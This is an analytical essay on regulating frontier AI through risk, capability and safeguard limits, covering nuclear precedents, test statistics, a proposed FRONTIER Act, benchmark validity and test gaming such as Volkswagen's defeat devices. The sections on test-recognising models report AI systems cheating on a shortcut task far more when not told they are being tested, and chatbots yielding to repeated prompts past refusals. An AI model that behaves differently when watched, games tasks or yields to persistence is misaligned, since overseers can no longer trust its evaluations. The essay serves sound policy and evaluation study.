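Limits on harm work for frequent, small accidents, but a catastrophe breaches them only after it has happened. Limits on risk apply before anyone is hurt. They also let a regulator treat different dangers consistently, because a death from a cyberattack counts the same as a death from a virus. But to apply them, the regulator needs an estimate of the risk.

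Capability limits need less information, since a tester can examine the model without knowing how many terrorists there are. But they are further from what the public cares about, because a dangerous ability may do no harm if nobody who would misuse it can get access. Safeguard limits don't account for how dangerous the model's abilities are. A 1% failure rate matters a great deal if the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but hardly at all if it could not.

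The capability and safeguard limits therefore work best together. A capability threshold can determine which models need strong protection, and a safeguard limit how strong that protection has to be. Thresholds based on training computation are cruder still, and should be used to pick out the models worth testing.

### Why developers chose capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examined the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by then. All three set thresholds for dangerous abilities, for instance in biology or hacking, but none specified how likely or how severe a harm the company would accept.

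The main reason to base a performance standard on capabilities rather than risk is that capabilities are easier to measure. A developer can test them on its own computers before release. To estimate risk, it would also have to know how many people want to cause harm, what they would need besides the model and how well society can defend itself. There are few past incidents to learn from, and governments hold much of the intelligence about attackers.

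Whoever sets a risk limit also has to name an acceptable number of deaths. In a survey that May cites, only 20% of officials who help write US building codes were comfortable doing that. Other industries offer little guidance. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country.

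An agreed numerical limit means little until someone defines which risks it covers and over what period. US regulators used to limit three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million each. They later replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million, which gave about the same protection even though the number was more than three times as high. Similarly, a limit on harm within 12 months of an AI model's release would miss a biological weapon that takes three years to build.

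Koessler and colleagues would have a company or regulator first choose an acceptable level of risk, then work out which AI abilities would push risk above that level without further safeguards, and use those abilities as the thresholds for everyday decisions. This would expose inconsistencies, such as a hacking threshold that allows far more expected harm than the biology one. It would also correct an omission they noticed in the companies' frameworks, where companies considered whether an ability could lead to disaster but mostly neglected how likely that was.

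A company under pressure to release a model may produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the question among several assessors, so that one estimates how much the model helps with acquiring a pathogen, another how much it helps with releasing it, and so on. No single assessor then controls the final figure.

Official documents have since mostly followed the companies' approach. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the text let them define those thresholds by capability. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should define risk tiers by capability, and risk estimates are optional. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill on frontier developers, would require large developers to identify "risk thresholds", but these would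 be used to assess whether a model has a dangerous capability, so they are capability thresholds in the terms used here.

### How nuclear regulators got from deaths to core damage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used the approach that Koessler and colleagues recommend. In 1986 it adopted the goal that people living near a reactor should face a risk of sudden death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. For an average American at the time, that came to roughly five in ten million per year, which is too low for any operator to show from its own records that it met the goal.

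The NRC therefore worked backwards from deaths to their causes. A reactor accident can kill nearby residents quickly only if the fuel overheats badly ("core damage") and a large amount of radioactive material then escapes before they can leave. The NRC came to use benchmarks of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years and one large early release per 100,000. If such a release gave a nearby resident a 3% chance of dying, the yearly risk would be 0.03 ÷ 100,000, or three in ten million, which is within the goal.

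Core damage is still too rare to measure its frequency by counting accidents. At the benchmark rate, a country with 100 reactors would have one such accident a century on average. Engineers instead calculate the frequency by listing the events that could start an accident and tracing what else would have to go wrong. In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators all fail to start on one in 1,000 of those occasions, and the crew fails to restore power in time in one in ten of those cases. This path leads to core damage once in 20 × 1,000 × 10 = 200,000 years. Engineers add up the frequencies of all such paths to get the plant's total.

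This takes data and models that the industry spent decades building. Pumps, valves and generators are similar from plant to plant and break fairly often, so operators had records of how often each kind failed. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the NRC published in 1975, combined such records into the first full estimates for whole plants. Interest in these estimates grew after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and in 1988 the NRC asked every operator to examine its own plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident.

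Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is the probability of a failure given the failures before it. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at once. An engineer who had assumed that the generators would fail independently would have calculated a tiny risk of losing so many together.

For routine oversight, the NRC uses measures that an inspector can count, such as emergency shutdowns and the hours a safety system is out of service. It also kept inspecting plants. According to May, inspectors still spent about 5,000 hours a year on a typical two-reactor plant. Of the NRC staff who answered a survey, 60% thought the new approach would reduce safety margins.

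An AI regulator could copy the structure but would have little data to put in it. The path to a biological attack might run through five steps: someone forms the plan, gets useful help from a model, obtains the materials, makes the weapon and releases it. Nobody has records comparable to maintenance logs for estimating the probability of each step. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of 243 in either direction. Data on a model's ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting files, should be much easier to collect, so a regulator should probably start there.

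### How much a clean test can prove

A developer may want to offer a record with no failures as proof of safety. How much that record proves depends on the number of trials.

If a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, a tester can rule out with 95% confidence any p that would make this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

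After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as three in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. The true number may be much lower, but 10,000 trials are too few to show that.

| Clean trials in a row | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
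| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |

Showing that a system's failure rate is below one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing that test, the system would need a true failure rate of about one in 58 million, far below the limit.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The company would have replaced the software many times by then, and strictly speaking, it would have to restart the test for each new version.

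Aviation's limits are even harder to verify from flight records. In the US, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. Proving this would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying continuously for more than 340 years. Manufacturers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts, much as nuclear engineers do.

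Testing a chatbot is far cheaper than road-testing a car. At a hypothetical price of one cent per request, 3 million requests would cost $30,000. But at that scale, a program would have to judge whether each answer was harmful. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would report about 300 false failures. If it missed the rare harmful answers, a lack of reported failures would not be evidence that the chatbot was safe.

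### Attackers and changing use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that future uses resemble them. The trials are not independent if a tester turns 50 basic requests into 10,000 by changing a few words in each. The model will probably treat the variants of a request alike, so the test may provide little more evidence than 50 trials would.

Attackers undermine the second assumption. Suppose that one wording in a million gets past a model's safeguards. Ordinary users sending 100 million varied requests would use such a wording about 100 times, mostly by accident. An attacker searches for one and, once they find it, can use it every time and post it online. For attackers, the failure rate may rise from one in a million to nearly 100% in an afternoon, although the model has not changed. Similarly, May found that in nuclear regulation, the probabilistic methods used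 for equipment failures worked badly for plant security.

For attackers, a better measure is the effort needed to break the safeguard. Safes are already rated this way. The American TL-30 label means that skilled testers with ordinary tools failed to break through the door in 30 minutes of working time. An AI law could require that a paid team of a stated size, with stated access to the model, fail to find a reliable way past the safeguards in 500 hours. The rating would expire when the model changed or better attack methods appeared. It would also apply only to attackers no more capable than the team, so the drafter has to decide which attackers the law is meant to stop.

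A model's failure rate can also rise through innocent changes in use. Suppose that a model fails once in a million ordinary requests and once in 1,000 long autonomous tasks. If long tasks make up 0.1% of its use, the overall rate is about two failures per million. If customers start using it for more long tasks and the share grows to 10%, the rate rises to about 101 per million. The developer could have passed an honest test at release and have a failure rate about fifty times higher a year later.

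A drafter can deal with this by setting a separate limit for each important kind of use and requiring the developer to grade a fresh random sample of real sessions every month. Sampling after release can't prevent the first failures, so it suits failures like deleting files better than failures like helping someone make a weapon. Neither remedy helps if the test doesn't measure safety.

### The FRONTIER Act's benchmark

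The most ambitious attempt to write an acceptable level of AI risk into law is in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January.

The bill would require "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" from the largest developers. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property, where the model helped with a weapon, acted without human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or escaped control. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office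 describes this standard as the benchmark for the licensed private assessors these developers would have to hire.

Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring $50 billion a year in benefits and thinks the worst plausible catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of that catastrophe is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. Two competent assessors could easily differ that much, and testing could not settle their disagreement, since nobody can run trials of an attempted catastrophe.

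The benefits are almost as hard to estimate as the risks. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators used company revenue as a rough measure of an industry's benefit to society. For AI, revenue would leave out most of the value of a new drug or a scientific discovery. The assessor also needs to know what to compare the model with. The bill excludes risks from information that people can already find outside AI models, but it has no matching exclusion for benefits, so medical advice that users could have found in a library may count in full. If a rival already sells an equally good model, most of the benefits might exist without the new one.

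A more basic problem is that the benchmark compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, so the more useful a model is, the more avoidable risk its developer may leave in place. In the example, the model passes at a 1% risk. Suppose a filter costing $20 million a year would cut the risk to 0.1%, reducing the expected loss by $9 billion. A sensible safety rule would require the filter, but the benchmark would not, because the benefits already outweigh the risk and, under the bill, assessors recommend only the corrections needed to reach the benchmark.

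British safety law addresses this with two requirements. A risk above a certain level is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it. Below that level, firms must still reduce the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Adding the second requirement to the bill would take one sentence. An assessor could often apply it without knowing the total risk, because it is much easier to judge that a cheap filter stops many attacks than to judge whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or 10%.

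Supporters like the benchmark partly because it is so general. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that technical criteria written for today's models would soon be wrong or irrelevant. Fathom, which also backs the bill, praises it for setting one public standard without writing a test method into law. Applicants for an assessor's licence would propose their own metrics and methods, and the Department of Commerce would judge whether these were adequate.

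The bill specifies the outcome and leaves the assessors to choose the measure, the limit and the test procedure, subject to any minimum requirements the department sets. This avoids lock-in, but a developer could then choose between assessors who use different measures, so the benchmark is arguably not a single standard.

The consequences of failing are also weak. A developer that fell short would have to explain within 14 days what it planned to do. The bill's fines of up to $1 million a day cover things like refusing an assessor access or not filing a report, but not missing the benchmark. An assessor would have to refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce only if the danger was imminent, and the Secretary could then restrict it. ARI's objection that the bill lets AI companies do the cost-benefit analysis for their own releases is too strong for the largest developers, because their assessors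 would make their own judgement. But an unfavourable judgement would not in itself stop a release.

An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to fall short of the standard, but this seems hard to establish. Neither a catastrophe nor a year without one would prove whether the assessor was right, because an event with a 1% chance sometimes happens and a much likelier one may not happen in a given year.

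An assessor could apply the benchmark in clear cases, such as a model that has few new uses but gives substantial help with pathogens. For most frontier models, the answer would depend on guesses about probability that the assessor couldn't test or defend. The department could reduce this guesswork by treating the benchmark as the NRC treated its goal for deaths near reactors. It would keep the comparison of benefits and risks as the aim, and use its power over assessments to publish capability thresholds and safeguard limits that assessors can check.

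## Whether AI tests measure safety well enough

If the Department of Commerce published capability thresholds and safeguard limits under the FRONTIER Act, assessors would have to apply them using whatever tests were available. Most AI tests are benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, and researchers designed most of them to compare models or guide research. A regulator needs more from a test, because a developer may contest a score in court if it keeps a product off the market, and the public may assume that a product that passes is safe.

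### What benchmarks measure

A test has "construct validity" if its score is good evidence about the thing it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of language model benchmarks. They searched about 46,000 papers from leading conferences up to 2024 and found 445 that introduced a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered the same questions about each.

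About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Such disputes were common for benchmarks of alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend), because researchers disagree about what a word like "harmlessness" covers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their tasks from whatever dataset was easiest to get. Convenient datasets can distort results without anyone noticing. For instance, a mathematics exam for students without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers.

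Only 16% of the papers gave an uncertainty estimate or used a statistical test to compare models, and only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately on how to classify it. The review leaves out the private tests that developers and government institutes run, which may be better.

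Contested definitions are a bigger problem for people drafting laws than missing uncertainty estimates, which testers can add fairly easily. If a statute required a passing score on a "harmlessness" benchmark, the people who wrote the benchmark would in effect have decided what the law forbids.

Developers sometimes measure something that is easier to count than the outcome they care about. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic gave two Claude models over 600 prompts about the elections to test whether they would search the web. The models searched 92% and 95% of the time, and Anthropic concluded that users were consistently getting up-to-date information. In October, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that one in three of Claude's answers about how to vote was wrong or outdated (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated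 Election Information*).

The two tests may have used different versions of Claude, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But a chatbot that searches the web can still be wrong. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a Washington Post analysis of more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots, found that many errors came from websites with false information. These sites often appeared to be partly AI-written.

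### Test scores and novices in the laboratory

Even a valid measure of knowledge may not predict harm. By 2025 the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. This result raises the concern that a novice with such a model could do some of what an expert can.

A 2025 laboratory study directly tested whether AI models help novices with biology lab work and found no clear advantage. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. A randomly chosen half could use the leading models and the internet, while the other half had only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resembled the steps in making a virus from a known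 genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seem to have helped a little with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences for the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

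So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect. The results for the core sequence are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Under the hypothetical capability limit, which allows a gain of ten percentage points over internet search, the models would pass on the core sequence, where they lowered success by 1.4 points, and fail on growing cells, where they raised it by 13.5 points. By a rough calculation, though, the true effect on growing cells could be anywhere from a 2-point loss to a 29-point gain, so neither the regulator nor the developer could prove its case in court. To narrow the margin of error to five points either way, a trial would need about 1,400 participants, more than nine times as many as this one had.

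Trials are also slow. This one ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. A repeat with 2026 models might well turn out differently, because they give less of the wrong advice that held these novices back.

Novices did much better on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This study was smaller and had a weaker design. Ten participants switched between the two conditions in a fixed order, and some had experience testing language models.

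Models from the same period made novices about four times as accurate on on-screen tasks but not clearly better in the laboratory. This is probably mainly because laboratory work takes manual skill, and because a novice has to know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. A high score on biology questions is therefore weak evidence that a model would enable a novice to make a weapon. A low score is better evidence of safety, because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to guide anyone through the work. Regulators can sensibly use this kind of test to decide which models need a closer look.

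### Average users and determined ones

The models in the on-screen study often scored higher alone than the novices using them. The novices were not making full use of the models, so a trial with ordinary volunteers will understate what a skilled user could achieve. A law on biological weapons is mostly concerned with the few most capable people who might try to make one.

Persistence also changes the result. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, describes how NPR, the US public broadcaster, asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. According to a summary of that story, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), all five declined at first. After two or three prompts, some of which only added that the user was in a hurry, four of them gave lists of candidates to a liberal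 and a conservative voter. (None did so for an independent voter.)

Only one chatbot in five still refused by the third request, but a test with a single request would have recorded a perfect refusal rate. OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to get a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. This objection is reasonable if the law is meant to protect ordinary voters, but it does not apply to weapons, where the user of concern is trying to get a particular response.

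Longer conversations can show problems that single questions miss. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave slightly fewer harmless answers to single requests than its predecessor did. In conversations of several turns, it did better than its predecessor on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

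To find the upper limit of a model's ability, a tester can give it tools, let it reason for longer, or use a version with less safety training. Anthropic used a version with less safety training when it tested whether Opus 5.5 could plan and run a covert influence campaign. This is sensible because an attacker may find a way around the safety training. But these results hold only for the methods testers had at the time. Somebody may later connect the model to a better tool, and its score will rise even though the model has not changed.

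The law could state how hard the tester must try, as with the 500-hour attack on safeguards, and require the tester to use any tools a real user could obtain. Otherwise a developer has a reason to prefer a tester who gives up early.

### Being right once and being right every time

A single pass through a set of questions doesn't show how consistently a model answers them. To study this, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants.

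On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family. All five could do every family of tasks at least some of the time, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than inability. One weaker model got nearly every family right at least once but only 18.6% of them consistently. Most of the errors were on images, where letting the models reason for longer helped much less than it did with text.

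The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a small panel had got wrong, so these percentages do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. The researchers were also not testing safety, but the gap between the two ways of counting matters a great deal for a legal limit.

A test of a dangerous ability should count a task as solved if the model solves it in any of several attempts, because an attacker can try a hack ten times and may need only one success. Moonshot did this when it gave its Kimi models three attempts at each software flaw. A safeguard, however, has to work every time. If a filter stops 98% of hazardous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of getting through at least once.

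Real attempts are not independent. A filter may block one request every time and miss another every time, so repeating a blocked request may achieve nothing. The tester therefore needs to repeat and reword each request, and report both the average and the number of requests that ever got through. If a law specifies only "98%", the developer can choose whichever way of counting gives the better result.

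### Which version of the product

Innovating for the Public Good's election study is among the largest outside tests of chatbots. It has collected over 150,000 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races, using the exact wording of popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. The share of wrong or outdated answers differed widely between products: one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Copilot and one in three for Claude.

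Anthropic replied that the nonprofit had done part of its research through Claude's developer interface, so some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit told NPR that it had compared answers from the developer interface and the website and found them similar. It has not published that comparison, and without it outsiders can't tell whether the choice of interface affected the results.

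Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that representatives of Meta, Google and Anthropic gave the same answer to an earlier test, pointing out that their election safeguards were meant for consumer chatbots. Anthropic said it hoped to improve the controls in the developer version later.

The objection has some merit, since voters normally use the website. But other companies build their own chatbots on the developer interface. If a law covers only the website, those companies' customers may get a version that nobody has tested.

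Testers can get very different numbers from the same product. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, describes a September study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. The Washington Post found that chatbots failed to give the congressional district for an address 48% of the time. These tests asked different questions and defined failure differently. An incomplete answer, for example, can be accurate as far as it goes. Language also affected results in the nonprofit's test, where seven products gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Each figure could be right for its own test, but a company can't know whether it is complying with the law until the law specifies which test to use.

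Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that the safeguards directed people to reliable sources and that misuse was rare. It also reports that more than 5% of US conversations on its Claude.ai service on Election Day were about elections or voting. The public needs to know how many people in those conversations got a wrong answer about how to vote, and only a check of real conversations could establish that.

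Deciding which version to test is a bigger problem when the tests are for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. If the developer had a duty to test "the model", it would be unclear which of the two to test.

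A test of ability should use the version with the fewest safeguards, because someone may steal that version or find a way around the safeguards. A test of safeguards should use the product as customers receive it and cover every version on offer. The test report should also name the version tested. For the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic tested the model's safety as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in normal use, so those results probably make the product look more dangerous than it is.

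### Models that recognise tests

Language models can often detect when they are being tested, and some appear to behave differently as a result, whereas a car responds to a crash the same way whether or not it is being tested.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones by reading a model's internal activity. This held for all six models studied. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would have identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time. This shows that the models contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the information affects their behavior.

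There is some evidence that newer models more often behave differently when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites figures from Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, an automated review of the model's internal activity found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. As cheema rightly complains, Anthropic didn't report how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. A model might become more careful when it suspects a test, or take more risks because it thinks nothing is at stake.

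*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong post (peralice, 2026), gives a rough measure of how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. Given a task on which it could cheat by taking a shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work as very tentative, and it covers a single task. But if the result holds up, a regulator that openly ran this benchmark would have seen about a fifth of the cheating that the same model showed without the announcement. The model may have suspected a test even without being told, so its cheating rate in ordinary use might be higher than 34%.

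Other research is more reassuring. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did, and another that found recognising a test and acting on that recognition to be separate abilities. In a third, researchers adjusted a model's internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users, although this requires access that an outside tester may not have. But the paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

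If a model lies or sabotages its task even when it may suspect that it is being watched, a regulator can still treat that as good evidence of a problem. A clean result is weaker evidence, and it gets weaker as models get better at recognising tests. Checking samples of real sessions avoids this difficulty for common faults, but it is unlikely to catch misconduct that occurs only rarely, when the stakes are high.

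### Four dangers compared

These weaknesses affect some dangers much more than others. The order in the table runs from the easiest to measure to the hardest.

| Danger | What a test can establish now | Main weakness | Legal use it could bear today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of misuse filters | How often the complete product answers hazardous requests, and how long skilled testers take to get through | New attacks appear after the test | A pass-or-fail limit with an expiry date |
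| Hacking ability | Whether a model can find flaws and turn them into working attacks | The link to real damage depends on how well targets defend themselves | A threshold that triggers safeguards and reporting |
| Help with biological weapons | What a model knows, and roughly how much it helps on screen | Laboratory trials are slow and too small | A screening score that triggers closer study |
| A model's own aims | How it behaves in situations that testers devise | It may recognise the test, and nobody can list the situations that matter | A duty to test, report and investigate failures |

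Filters are the best candidate for a limit because testers can send requests to the same system that a misuser would face, so they don't have to infer much. The drafter should set two limits, one on hazardous requests that get through and one on legitimate requests that the filter blocks. With only the first limit, a developer could pass by blocking nearly everything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that, because the model had become better at hacking, the company chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests. It also reports that the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity" way around them. How reassuring that is depends on how thorough the search was, so a legal limit should state how thorough it has to be.

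Hacking ability is almost as easy to measure, since a computer can check whether an attack worked. Results from different testers can also be compared. The British and American institutes scored Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on turning known flaws into attacks, and anyone with access to the tests could try to reproduce those scores. A maximum permitted score would make little sense, however, because people who defend software need the same ability. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for flaws in source code, which helps defenders and may be intended to. A high score is better used to decide which models need strong filters, secure weights and early notice to the government.

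For biology, companies make a judgement based on many tests. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. This kind of judgement is a reasonable basis for a company's safety programme, but as a legal limit it would invite disputes, because two careful assessors could read the same results differently and no trial so far is big enough to settle the disagreement. A law can still require stronger safeguards for any model that scores above a set level on biology questions. Some models would then carry safeguards they don't need, but while the evidence from laboratories is this thin, that seems better than leaving other models without safeguards they do need.

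Tests of a model's own aims are the least suitable for setting a limit. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Those evaluations were meant to measure something else, so the company learned about this danger partly by accident. A statute could cap the measured rate of cheating on a named task, but compliance would show little about what a model would do with real power and no obvious observer.

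### Whether legal use would improve the tests

Supporters of performance standards can reply that measures are often poor until decisions depend on them. A researcher who publishes a benchmark gains little from running it on 1,400 people or checking it against real incidents. A company that could lose a product launch, or a regulator that must defend a score in court, has a much stronger reason to pay for that work.

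Many of the faults look fixable. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations based on their findings, with a checklist for each, and most of the steps are ordinary good practice. A benchmark's makers should define what they are measuring, choose tasks that represent it, and check that unrelated difficulties, such as a fussy answer format, don't affect the score. A regulator could reject any test that did not meet such a checklist. Nuclear regulation is an encouraging precedent, because estimates of accident risk became much more useful after the regulator began asking for them.

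Tests improve when people can compare scores with what happened later. Nuclear engineers could do this because they had records of pumps and valves that had failed. It should also be possible for tests of misuse filters, because companies and police will discover some of the misuse that gets through, and for tests of hacking ability, because victims report attacks. For biological weapons, everyone hopes there will be no attacks to compare with the scores. For a model's aims, a good record may mean only that the model has not yet faced a situation that would reveal a problem. In those two areas, a legal demand for tests would probably produce more tests and more precise scores without making anyone much surer of what the scores mean. It would also give developers a stronger reason to tune their models to the tests.

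The law could also keep a test in use after it has stopped being informative, which can happen quickly. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, lists nine tests in its current index and 14 that it now classes as "legacy", including Humanity's Last Exam, which came out in early 2025. A statute should therefore describe what a test has to show and let the regulator name the test.

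An AI law could follow the US meat rules, which set a limit for salmonella but only required testing for E. coli. It would set a limit for filters now and require developers to run and publish tests of biological assistance, without a penalty for a bad score. If the published results and larger trials showed what a given score meant in a laboratory, the regulator could add a limit for biological assistance.

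## How products pass a safety test and still fail its purpose

When a company's sales depend on a test, it designs its products with that test in mind. Regulators of cars, medicines and houses saw the problems this can cause decades before anyone tested AI models. Cary Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, in The Regulatory Review, sorts these problems into three kinds. Some firms commit fraud by hiding how a product really performs. Others meet the letter of the standard in whatever way suits them best, and the public gets less protection than the regulator intended. Sometimes a firm passes honestly but its product does harm that nobody thought to test for, which Coglianese calls "tunnel vision". Penalties may deter fraud, but they don't address harms that the regulator didn't think to measure.

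### Diesel engines

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the US, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected the official emissions test. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the regulator's list of what the software monitored, including steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. During a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it weakened them, and some models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

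The laboratory test could not reveal this because the test never varied. A small non-profit, not the government, paid for the road tests of two Volkswagen cars that uncovered it. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, researchers at West Virginia University ran the tests in 2014 with the International Council on Clean Transportation. In September 2015 the EPA formally accused Volkswagen, and a week later the agency announced that it would screen for such software in its routine checks. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies. The Justice Department said the company had also lied and obstructed justice to keep the scheme going.

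The EPA had already seen something similar in heavy truck engines. It alleged that from 1987 to 1998, manufacturers programmed the engines to change the timing of fuel injection on the highway. This saved fuel but raised nitrogen oxides to two or three times the limit, as the US District Court for the District of Columbia explains in *United States of America v. Caterpillar, Inc*. The laboratory test didn't trigger the change, so the engines, 1.3 million by the EPA's count, passed. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the excess pollution at more than a million tons and report that it may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths.

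The engine makers replied that the rules had not clearly prohibited what they did. They settled in 1998 without admitting liability, so no court decided whether they had broken the law or exploited a gap in it. Accounts also differ on how long the EPA had known about the problem. The agency said it found the problem in 1997, while retesting an engine that had failed its first test. A House committee's staff report concluded that people had been warning the agency since 1991. If the report is right, a better test would not have been enough, because someone also had to act on the warnings.

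The settlement required the makers to meet a stricter limit 15 months early. Regulators also began to limit an engine's emissions on the road to 1.5 times its certified level. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* describes a gap that remained. Pollution controls cool down and stop working properly when a truck idles or moves slowly, and the federal laboratory test did not cover these conditions. Some states introduced a separate test for them. In August 2026, the California Attorney General and other states and cities opposed an EPA proposal to change the compliance rules and test procedures, saying that it would increase emissions (California Attorney General, 2026).

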